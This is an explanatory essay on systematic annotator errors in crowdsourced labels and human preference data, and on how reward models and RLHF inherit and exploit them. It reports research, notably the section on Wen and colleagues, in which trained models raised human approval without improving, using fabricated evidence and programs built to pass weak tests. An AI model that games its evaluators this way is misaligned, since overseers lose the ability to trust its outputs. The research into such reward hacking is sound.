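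In six image-labelling tasks, the new instructions improved accuracy, and ambiguous examples worked better than randomly chosen ones. Pradhan and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Krivosheev and colleagues, who found that warning workers about easily confused labels can improve their work. The method requires an extra round of paid work before labelling starts, and time from someone who can decide the borderline cases. For the invented example, a useful pair would be two answers containing only true sentences, one of which omits a fact that would reverse its meaning. This pair would teach annotators the rule but not the facts they need to apply it to other answers.

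### A "cannot tell" option and soft labels

When annotators have to choose a category, their guesses look the same as their firm judgements. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 30 crowd workers read short phrases and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. For one phrase about wanting quality whatever the brand, 63 per cent chose "don't know / unsure". Without that option, those workers would have had to guess.

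Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, calculated when such an option saves money. Projects have to pay for "unsure" answers too, or people will guess to earn more. Suppose annotators choose between two labels and are right 60 per cent of the time on average. The number of people needed for a reliable majority is then roughly proportional to 1/(2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 25. If only those who are right at least 80 per cent of the time give a label, and they make up 30 per cent of the crowd, the figure is 1/((2 × 0.8 − 1)² × 0.3), or about 9. If they make up only 10 per cent, it rises to 28, and the option wastes money. (These are the main terms of upper bounds, so they are only a guide.)

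Ding and Zhou assume that confident people are more often right. That assumption can fail when confusion is systematic, because an annotator who doesn't know what a misleading answer leaves out has no reason to feel unsure. A "cannot tell" option could also become another catch-all category, although *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) argues, citing earlier research, that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage people to avoid hard decisions.

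That study collects soft labels, which record a probability for each category instead of a single choice. Annotators looked at a picture of a digit and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. This takes ten questions per picture instead of one, but it makes people consider alternatives they might otherwise overlook. Turning votes into shares takes less work, so that two votes for anger and one for annoyance become 67 and 33 per cent.

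Soft labels suit texts that can reasonably be read in more than one way, such as the one about the person gliding with a parachute, but they preserve the crowd's confusions along with its legitimate disagreements.

### Expert checks on confusable pairs

Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to send them the labels most likely to be wrong. In *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Younesian, Hong and colleagues, 2020), a classifier picked informative images for an expert to relabel. Relabelling 10 per cent of the data was enough for a simple classifier to exceed 90 per cent accuracy.

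In the word-sense project, language models flagged 363 of about 4,900 test items for review by the three lexicographers, who changed 211 of the labels and removed another 56 items as unanswerable. Nearly three quarters of the flagged items therefore had a problem. Under the corrected labels, 190 of one model's answers that had been marked wrong were right, and only 5 that had been marked right were wrong.

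A project without a strong model can use a second annotator instead. In the invented example, suppose a second person labels all 10,000 answers and an expert checks only those that one person called accurate and the other misleading. If the annotators err independently, the expert would check about 1,685 answers and correct the first person's label on about 854 of them, or one in two, compared with one in five for answers picked at random. This requires 10,000 extra crowd labels as well as the expert's time.

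The checks would find only half of the 1,000 misleading answers that the first annotator called accurate. Both annotators chose "accurate" for another 400, and the second chose "false" for the remaining 100. If all annotators make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the expert has nothing to review. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their project, and say that estimating how many errors remain among the items no model flagged would require experts to check a random sample of them.

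## What systematic confusion means when people compare two answers

In a preference comparison, the only labels are "A is better" and "B is better". Which answer is called A is arbitrary, so the labels aren't similar categories in any useful sense. A two-by-two confusion matrix would show how often people choose the worse answer and whether they favour the answer on the left, but not what misled them.

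When people compare two answers, they can confuse one quality with another. They can mistake an answer that sounds right for one that is right, or a long answer for a thorough one. They can also choose the worse answer simply because the two are almost equally good. The standard formula for comparisons allows for mistakes between nearly equal answers, but not for mistakes that depend on a feature such as length.

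### Mistakes between nearly equal answers

The usual formula for reward models, introduced in the first section, comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. A flip is a choice of the worse answer. The formula predicts flips in 27 per cent of choices when the scores differ by one point, 12 per cent at two points and 2 per cent at four.

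Flips of this kind are useful because their frequency shows how far apart two answers are. If a share p of annotators prefers one answer, the difference in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a majority of 88 per cent implies a difference of about two points. If nobody ever flipped, the choices would show which answer is better but not by how much. Even with flips, the choices never reveal the scores themselves, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

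The annotators in the invented example would fit this formula well. Suppose that each annotator privately labels both answers, prefers the one with the better label and tosses a coin if the labels match. The confusion matrix implies that they would then flip 24.2 per cent of comparisons between an accurate and a misleading answer, and 13.3 per cent of those between a misleading and a false one. These rates imply differences of 1.14 and 1.88 points. The sum of these differences implies a flip rate of 4.7 per cent for comparisons between accurate and false answers, close to the actual rate of 4.3 per cent. A reward model would therefore rank the three kinds of answer correctly, even though the annotators mislabel half of the misleading ones.

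### When a feature decides the choice

People probably don't toss a coin when two answers seem equally good. In the invented example, annotators give an accurate and a misleading answer the same label 40 per cent of the time, so something else has to decide. Suppose they choose whichever answer sounds more confident, and toss a coin only if both sound equally confident. The flip rates then depend on which answer that is:

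| Better answer / worse answer | Better one sounds more confident | Equally confident | Worse one sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate / misleading | 4.2% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| Misleading / false | 4.5% | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| Accurate / false | 0.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |

A table like this is the equivalent, for comparisons, of a confusion matrix. Its rows show which kinds of answer people compare, and its columns show which answer a feature favours. If flips depended only on quality, the three columns would be the same.

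As in the earlier sections, the averages can hide a worse problem. In the mixture of subtle and clumsy answers, annotators call the subtle ones accurate 70 per cent of the time. The flip rate between accurate and subtly misleading answers is then 6.0 per cent when the accurate one sounds more confident and 71.8 per cent when the misleading one does. The second rate is above 50 per cent, the tipping point for two possible labels, so a reward model that recognises these answers would learn to score a confident, subtly misleading answer above a hesitant accurate one.

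The Bradley–Terry formula can't reveal that anything is wrong. Suppose annotators choose according to

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(Δq + *b*Δf)

where Δq is the difference in quality, Δf is the difference in confidence, and *b* is how much confidence sways them. A reward model that gives each answer the score q + *b*f predicts these choices perfectly. If an accurate answer is better by 1 point, but the misleading one gains 1.5 points from its confidence, 62 per cent of annotators will prefer the misleading one. The reward model will then treat it as the better answer by half a point.

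Liu and colleagues show how such a weight enters the scores. In the simplest kind of reward model, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and training amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Any feature that sways annotators gets its own weight. More comparisons make the estimate of that weight more precise, but they don't show whether the feature should affect the score.

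### How to measure flip rates

The direct way to fill the table is to have experts decide which answer in each pair is better, and then count the crowd's flips separately for each column. Experts would have to judge about 380 pairs to estimate one flip rate near 50 per cent to within 5 percentage points, so the nine cells above could need around 3,400 pairs for one feature alone.

It takes less work to write two versions of the same answer that differ in a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because both versions in the comparison are rewrites, side effects of rewriting are less likely to affect it. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the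 majority decided.

If the two versions are equally good, any consistent preference must come from the feature. But some of these features, such as vagueness and padding, make an answer worse, and a person who rejects the worse version is judging its quality correctly. The results therefore need further checks before they go in a row for equally good answers.

### Evidence from human judges

An early experiment suggests that people mistake confidence for correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models produce 1,500 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound assertive, cautious, complex or simple, or specified no style. One group of crowd workers rated the texts' overall quality, another looked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and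 complex the texts were. The researchers checked 300 of the texts carefully themselves and used their own judgments as a stand-in for the truth.

The table shows the share of texts in which each side found factual errors, leaving out texts in which the model refused the request:

| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

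The crowd found errors about half as often as the researchers in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough because they come from 300 texts in five styles, or at most about 60 per style. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the crowd found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most.

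Hosking and colleagues found another sign that people mix up qualities. To check attention, they sometimes showed workers a text written for a different request. Such a text is irrelevant but not necessarily inaccurate, and the instructions told workers to judge facts separately from the request. Workers still reported more factual errors in these texts. Their bad impression of a text's relevance seems to have affected their judgement of its accuracy.

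Assertive texts also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be because assertiveness sways people or because better texts tend to be more assertive. The workers saw two texts at a time but scored each one separately, so the experiment measured confusion between qualities rather than flips.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, says that reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It attributes this to unreliable feedback from annotators. Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train several reward models, only partly support this. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. These aren't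 flip rates, because nobody had established which answers were better, and a list may suit many questions.

In the controlled pairs, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features, with an average correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. They chose the flattering version only about half the time. A language model generated the opinions being flattered, so annotators may not have shared them, and flattery might work better on the person it is aimed at. Reward models trained on the collection favoured the same features, with a correlation of +0.36. A reward model can therefore have a stronger bias than people show in a direct test, and its bias doesn't prove that its annotators were confused.

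Smaller studies from 2026 also give a mixed picture:

- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers that differed in formatting. They chose the version with headings, lists and similar markup 57 per cent of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference with so few pairs. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose it almost every time.
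- In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people agreed about equally with a human's and an AI's comments on ableist sentences when they judged them one sentence at a time. But when asked for an overall preference, 43.9 per cent chose the AI's comments and 23.4 per cent the human's. The paper attributes the difference to style and structure. Clear writing is a real advantage, so this doesn't have to be a mistake, but a reward model can't tell from the overall choice that the comments were about equally accurate.
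- In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people judged 39 of 96 pairs of answers equally good. In the other 57 pairs, they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72 per cent of the time. The remaining 16 could be flips, errors by the language model or reasonable preferences for something other than correctness. Without the option to call two answers equal, the 39 ties would have become 39 more or less arbitrary choices.

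There is good evidence that a confident tone makes people overlook factual errors. It is much less clear that length, formatting or flattery makes people choose worse answers.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Several datasets of human preferences are public, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how many of their labels are wrong:

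| Dataset | Who made the judgements | Samples | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

They used Cleanlab, a program that implements confident learning, the method that uses a classifier to find suspect labels. The paper gives few details of how they applied it to each dataset. In the rest of their work, they score answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs. They probably did the same here, since the 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set.

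If so, a flagged label may be correct. An annotator may reject a good answer because the other one was even better, and a classifier given only the rejected answer will predict that it was chosen. Suppose both answers in each pair come at random from the same pool, and annotators always choose the better one. An answer that is better than 70 per cent of the pool then wins 70 per cent of its comparisons. Even a classifier given each answer's exact rank would be wrong 25 per cent of the time if it saw only one answer from each pair, and confident learning would estimate that about 17 per cent of the labels are wrong, although every label is correct.

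SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and those votes also depend on jokes, timing and who happened to be reading. If a comment's text is a poor predictor of its votes, a classifier will contradict nearly half of the labels. The 47.77 per cent may therefore mostly measure how hard the votes are to predict.

A low estimate doesn't guarantee good labels either, though Pan and colleagues treat the three datasets with the lowest estimates as reliable enough to test other methods on. Confident learning misses errors that a classifier can predict, as it did with the subtly misleading answers. If HelpSteer's annotators consistently overrated confident answers, the classifier would learn to overrate them too, and Cleanlab would have no basis for flagging those labels.

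### Graded comparisons

Some projects ask annotators how much better an answer is, for example "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". These grades do have neighbours, as the classes in a labelling task do. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, extended the Bradley–Terry formula to them. They divide the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade, and learn the thresholds between the intervals from the data. If s is the difference in scores, then

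P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 1.5 points, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and the thresholds on the negative side mirror these. If one answer is 1 point better than the other, annotators call it slightly better 24 per cent of the time, better 26 per cent and significantly better 12 per cent. They call the two equal 20 per cent of the time and prefer the worse answer 18 per cent. The formula therefore predicts that annotators will confuse neighbouring grades, just as the original predicts flips between nearly equal answers.

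Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well this method copes with bad labels. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators used seven grades from −3 to +3, and corrupted a growing share of the labels in one of two ways. In what they call a systematic shift, a label moved one grade up or down with equal probability. In random corruption, they replaced it with any of the seven grades. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers:

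| Share of labels corrupted | One grade up or down | Any grade at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm, while replacing every label at random left the model performing close to chance. The model did better with all labels shifted than with three quarters shifted, so results vary by a few points for no clear reason. On a second benchmark, shifting every label lowered accuracy only from 0.654 to 0.647.

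Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, up as often as down, whatever the answers were like, so most of the errors cancelled out. The experiment therefore didn't test a bias in one direction, which is what systematic confusion means here, although they conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. A shift of one grade also can't reverse a preference, because it can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but not into "slightly worse". Random replacement reverses a preference three times out of seven. The experiment does show that confusing neighbouring grades is much less harmful than choosing grades at random.

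A harder test would move every grade one step towards the longer answer. Annotators would then call a slightly worse answer equal if it was longer, and call an equal one slightly better. The thresholds couldn't correct this, because they are the same whichever answer is longer. They could correct for annotators who always exaggerate by saying "better" when they mean "slightly better", but Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test that either.

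### Preferences that change

All of these calculations assume that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have none. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on subjects they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

They looked in two datasets with scales from 0 to 100 for people who had rated very similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9 per cent). In 44 of those 136, the question, the answer and the chatbot were all identical. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

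Ghafouri and colleagues think the reply to "Hello" gave people nothing to have a preference about, and they put 25 of the 44 cases in this group. They classify another 14, including the one about Kanye West, as preferences that people constructed on the spot. That reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating depends on which view comes to mind. Most of the remaining cases look like careless reading. The sorting relies heavily on what the text was about, so it can't prove what anyone was thinking.

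In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7 per cent of cases. That figure overstates inconsistency, because more than half of the cases compare requests that differ in harmfulness. Where the requests were equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent.

These inconsistencies didn't average out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. But the new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, so removing inconsistent people may simply keep the strictest ones.

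Ratings from 0 to 100 also exaggerate the problem for comparisons. A person whose idea of a "60" changes from day to day may still prefer the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

### The annotator's state

Preferences could also change with an annotator's working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged stress might favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores depend on the annotator's state, and the reward model learns from a mixture of states.

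The effects of annotators' states on their choices cancel out if each pushes in a different direction, but not if stress pushes everyone the same way. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators are under stress, and this makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. For two equally good answers, the reassuring one then wins 53 per cent of the time instead of 50, and its score is 0.12 points higher. Adding more annotators from the same workforce wouldn't change this.

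Shared conditions also make annotators less independent. If people work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, and all the numbers are illustrative. Their evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderation, where people see disturbing material for long hours with little support. They have no direct evidence that stress affects preference comparisons. Testing the idea properly would require records of what each annotator had worked on before, which companies rarely publish.

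### Can better noise models solve this?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a good enough noise model might account for all of this inconsistency, since statisticians can already extend the Bradley–Terry formula with separate settings for each annotator and each item. They reply that different causes need different remedies. A project should discard answers from people with no opinion, but rewrite the question if people understand it differently. They add that the inconsistency they found leans in one direction, which a standard noise model handles badly.

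The objection is right about people who have no preference. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators choose at random, while the rest prefer the better answer 73 per cent of the time. The better answer then wins 66 per cent of comparisons, and the estimated difference falls from 1 point to 0.67. The order is still correct, and a model that estimates each annotator's reliability can recover much of the difference. Preferences that people construct on the spot needn't be a problem either. If someone prefers an answer in three situations out of four, it is fair to say they moderately prefer it.

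Modeling each annotator separately does not reveal a bias that they all share. Suppose three annotators give answer length weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A model with separate settings for each person can estimate how these weights differ. But the annotators would make the same choices whether length deserves a weight of 0.5 and they deviate from it by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, or length deserves no weight and all three overvalue it. The comparisons provide no evidence about which is true.

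Pan and colleagues' own method has the same limit. It ignores labels that conflict with those of similar answers, and it outperformed 15 other methods on artificially flipped labels. They warn that it may fail if the errors follow a pattern that looks like a genuine one. If everyone prefers confident answers, similar answers get similar labels, so the method finds no conflict. A noise model needs information from outside the crowd to separate a feature's real value from its influence on annotators, such as expert verdicts on pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more confident.

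## What happens when a model is optimised against systematic errors

A classifier that learns a crowd's mistakes repeats them on texts that other people wrote. A chatbot writes its own texts, so training it on human feedback can also produce more of the texts that people misjudge. The argument that this will happen has four steps:

1. Annotators' mistakes follow features of an answer that a model can recognise.
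2. A reward model trained on their judgements learns to score those features highly.
3. Training a chatbot against the reward model produces more answers with those features, whether or not the answers get better.
4. More judgements from the same kind of annotator don't help, because they contain the same mistakes.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. The size of the problem depends on which other answers the chatbot could have given.

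### What each kind of answer earns

Suppose that in the invented example, developers give the chatbot a reward of 1 whenever an annotator labels its answer "accurate" and 0 otherwise. The average reward for each kind of answer is then the probability of that label:

| Kind of answer | Correct labels | The crowd's labels | Same number of errors, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
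| Misleading | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| False | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An accurate answer gets the highest reward in every column. When the chatbot can't answer a question accurately, a misleading answer gets eight times the reward of a false one under the crowd's labels. With correct labels or evenly spread errors, the two get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

A chatbot often has some chance of being right. Suppose a straightforward attempt is accurate with probability *q* and false otherwise. With the crowd's labels, its average reward is 0.92*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 0.40 for a misleading answer only if *q* is above about 0.40. With evenly spread errors, its average reward is 0.10 + 0.70*q*, so an attempt is better than a misleading answer however small the chance of success.

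The chatbot's training also affects which misleading answers the annotators see. In the mixture, subtle answers receive a reward of 0.70 and clumsy ones 0.10. If the chatbot learned to produce only subtle ones, the share of misleading answers that pass would rise from 40 to 70 per cent without any annotator becoming worse at spotting them. A straightforward attempt would then need about a 75 per cent chance of success to receive the same reward.

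### Does a reward model copy its annotators' errors?

In the experiments on news items and marketplace products, classifiers could predict which wrong labels people would choose, so at least some human errors follow recognisable features. Ordinary training pushes a reward model to learn these errors. Pan and colleagues show that the model's expected loss on an answer is the average of its losses against the right and wrong labels, weighted by how likely each label is. Since annotators call 40 per cent of misleading answers accurate, the score that best fits their labels for these answers is 0.40, rather than the correct score of 0.

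*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses the conjecture that a model which already represents what people want may correct the mistakes in their feedback, because the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of that feedback.

Researchers at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), using a small model in place of the annotators. They trained the small model (the supervisor) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. They then measured how far the student closed the gap between the supervisor and the same large model trained on correct labels. In a test on photographs, the supervisor got 56.6 per cent right, the student 64.2 per cent, and the large model trained on correct labels 74.9 per cent, so the student closed 7.6/18.3, or 41.5 per cent,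 of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It closed nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues also trained it to make confident predictions, even ones that contradicted those labels.

Reward models did much worse. Burns and colleagues gave the students extra practice on the texts to be compared and stopped training at the point of highest accuracy, which can only be found with correct labels. The students still closed only 30 to 40 per cent of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data.

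Students also agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. One would expect the opposite if greater capacity only made students better at imitating.

In some experiments, Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of error at the same error rate. In one, on science questions, they built supervisors whose predictions the student could reproduce exactly, and the student was hardly more accurate than those supervisors. When the labels contained the same number of random errors instead, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they added the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. The student then closed 0.2 per cent of the gap, compared with about 20 per cent without the added answer.

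Theoretical work has reached similar conclusions. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student corrects its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a simple linear student's error exactly equals the error it would make even with correct labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the students trained on them have errors of 3 and 6.

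By this formula, a student that can represent more features never inherits less of the supervisor's error, and may inherit more. Yet larger students copied less in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. This may be because the students were fine-tuned on limited data, and their supervisors were small language models, whose quirks a large model is unlikely to have learned. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may understate the problem of copying human errors, because future models will learn from human text and be very good at predicting what people think and say.

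Later work has extended these results but has not closed the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones, and proposes learning which labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that earlier studies generally assumed clean data, although supervisors often have systematic biases. It develops a theory for biases caused by unequal group sizes and proposes a remedy.

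A reward model can filter out human errors that it can't predict. The best evidence suggests that it doesn't filter out predictable ones, but that evidence comes mostly from models imitating other models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on human preferences and found that the models didn't filter out features such as jargon and flattery. The models favoured responses that exaggerated these features more than people did.

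### Higher approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether optimisation exploits human mistakes. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five readers judged the answers and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, without knowing which came from before training and which from after. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

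For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people judged programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests. This rule predicted people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as another person's verdict did (0.63), and better than the program's correctness did (0.49). The evaluators' mistakes on programs therefore followed a simple pattern.

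| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare answers to the same questions. After training, the wrong answers were harder to recognise.

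The trained model's answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs were harder to read, so people had to rely on tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model's training, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. Most importantly, when the researchers trained models on true correctness, the answers improved and people approved wrong ones far less often. This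 suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The evaluators who judged the passages were weak even before the training, though. They chose between two options and were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. People with enough time to check would leave less to exploit. The programming reward was also a rule that the researchers designed, so only the results on passages tested the whole chain from human judgements to reward model to chatbot. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

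*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which an AI judge graded a model's medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent as training went on. There was no such trend with a strong judge. If human judges are similar, the harm depends a great deal on how hard the answers are for them to check.

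### Limits on optimisation

One objection is that developers don't optimise without limit. They usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its behaviour before the training. With the standard penalty, known as a KL penalty, the best the chatbot can do is to follow this rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose that on a hard question the chatbot can give only misleading or false answers, and at first gives each half the time. On an easy question, it starts with accurate and misleading answers in equal numbers. With the crowd's labels, the rule leads to these shares:

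| Penalty β | Hard question: misleading, not false | Easy question: accurate, not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 99% |

A strong penalty keeps the chatbot from becoming much more misleading, but also from becoming much more accurate. The trade-off gets worse if the misleading answers are subtle. With β at 0.25, 93 per cent of answers to the hard question would be misleading, while only 71 per cent of answers to the easy one would be accurate. If the errors had been evenly spread, the share of misleading answers to the hard question would have stayed at 50 per cent whatever the penalty.

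Developers could instead stop training early. In the weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, stopping at the best point closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point required correct labels. Choosing the point with the supervisor's own labels gave only about a third of the benefit.

Limits therefore reduce the damage, and they may explain why ordinary chatbots are less misleading than we would expect from the argument. But they also prevent some of the improvement, and setting them well requires trusted labels.

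### Wrong answers on checkable tasks

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer against a reference solution or a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is useful for studying errors because researchers usually know whether an answer is correct and can add mistakes on purpose.

In the usual method, the model produces several answers to the same question, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Only differences in reward matter. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability *a* and rejects right ones with probability *m*, a right answer earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. Gupta and Joshi call the difference *J*:

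*J* = 1 − *a* − *m*

If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the model learns at a rate proportional to *J*, stops learning when *J* is 0 and gets worse when *J* is negative.

In the invented example, *J* can't reveal the kind of error that matters. It is about 0.70 when the errors are spread evenly. The original crowd accepts 1,075 of the 4,000 inaccurate answers and rejects 8 per cent of the accurate ones, so its *J* is 1 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.65. The two figures are close, although only the original crowd rewards misleading answers more than false ones. If all the inaccurate answers became subtly misleading, the original crowd's *J* would drop to 0.22.

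Several studies concluded that this kind of training tolerates a lot of error. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when it was trained without errors. Shao and colleagues trained a model on reference answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy was within 5 per cent of what the same model achieved when trained on correct answers.

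Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute this. They examined 20 of Shao and colleagues' "wrong" reference answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several correct answers but the original solution listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to match equivalent answers written differently. With the help of a language model, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points below training on correct ones, depending on the test, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in a box.

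The box result shows that some of the improvement needs no correct answers, so an improvement after training on wrong answers isn't evidence that the model learned from them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used, may also have had inflated test scores from the start, because its training data probably included one popular test. Gupta and Joshi report that it could complete 54.6 per cent of that test's problems when given 60 per cent of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8 per cent.

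The wrong answers in this dataset were systematic in an unusual way because they came from the same model's own mistakes, which it already tended to produce. During training, the model earned 149 per cent more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and it explored fewer alternatives. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as reference answers, and the model became worse than before any training. This doesn't contradict the claim that random errors are mild, because with a random reference answer practically every right answer is marked wrong, and *J* is no longer positive.

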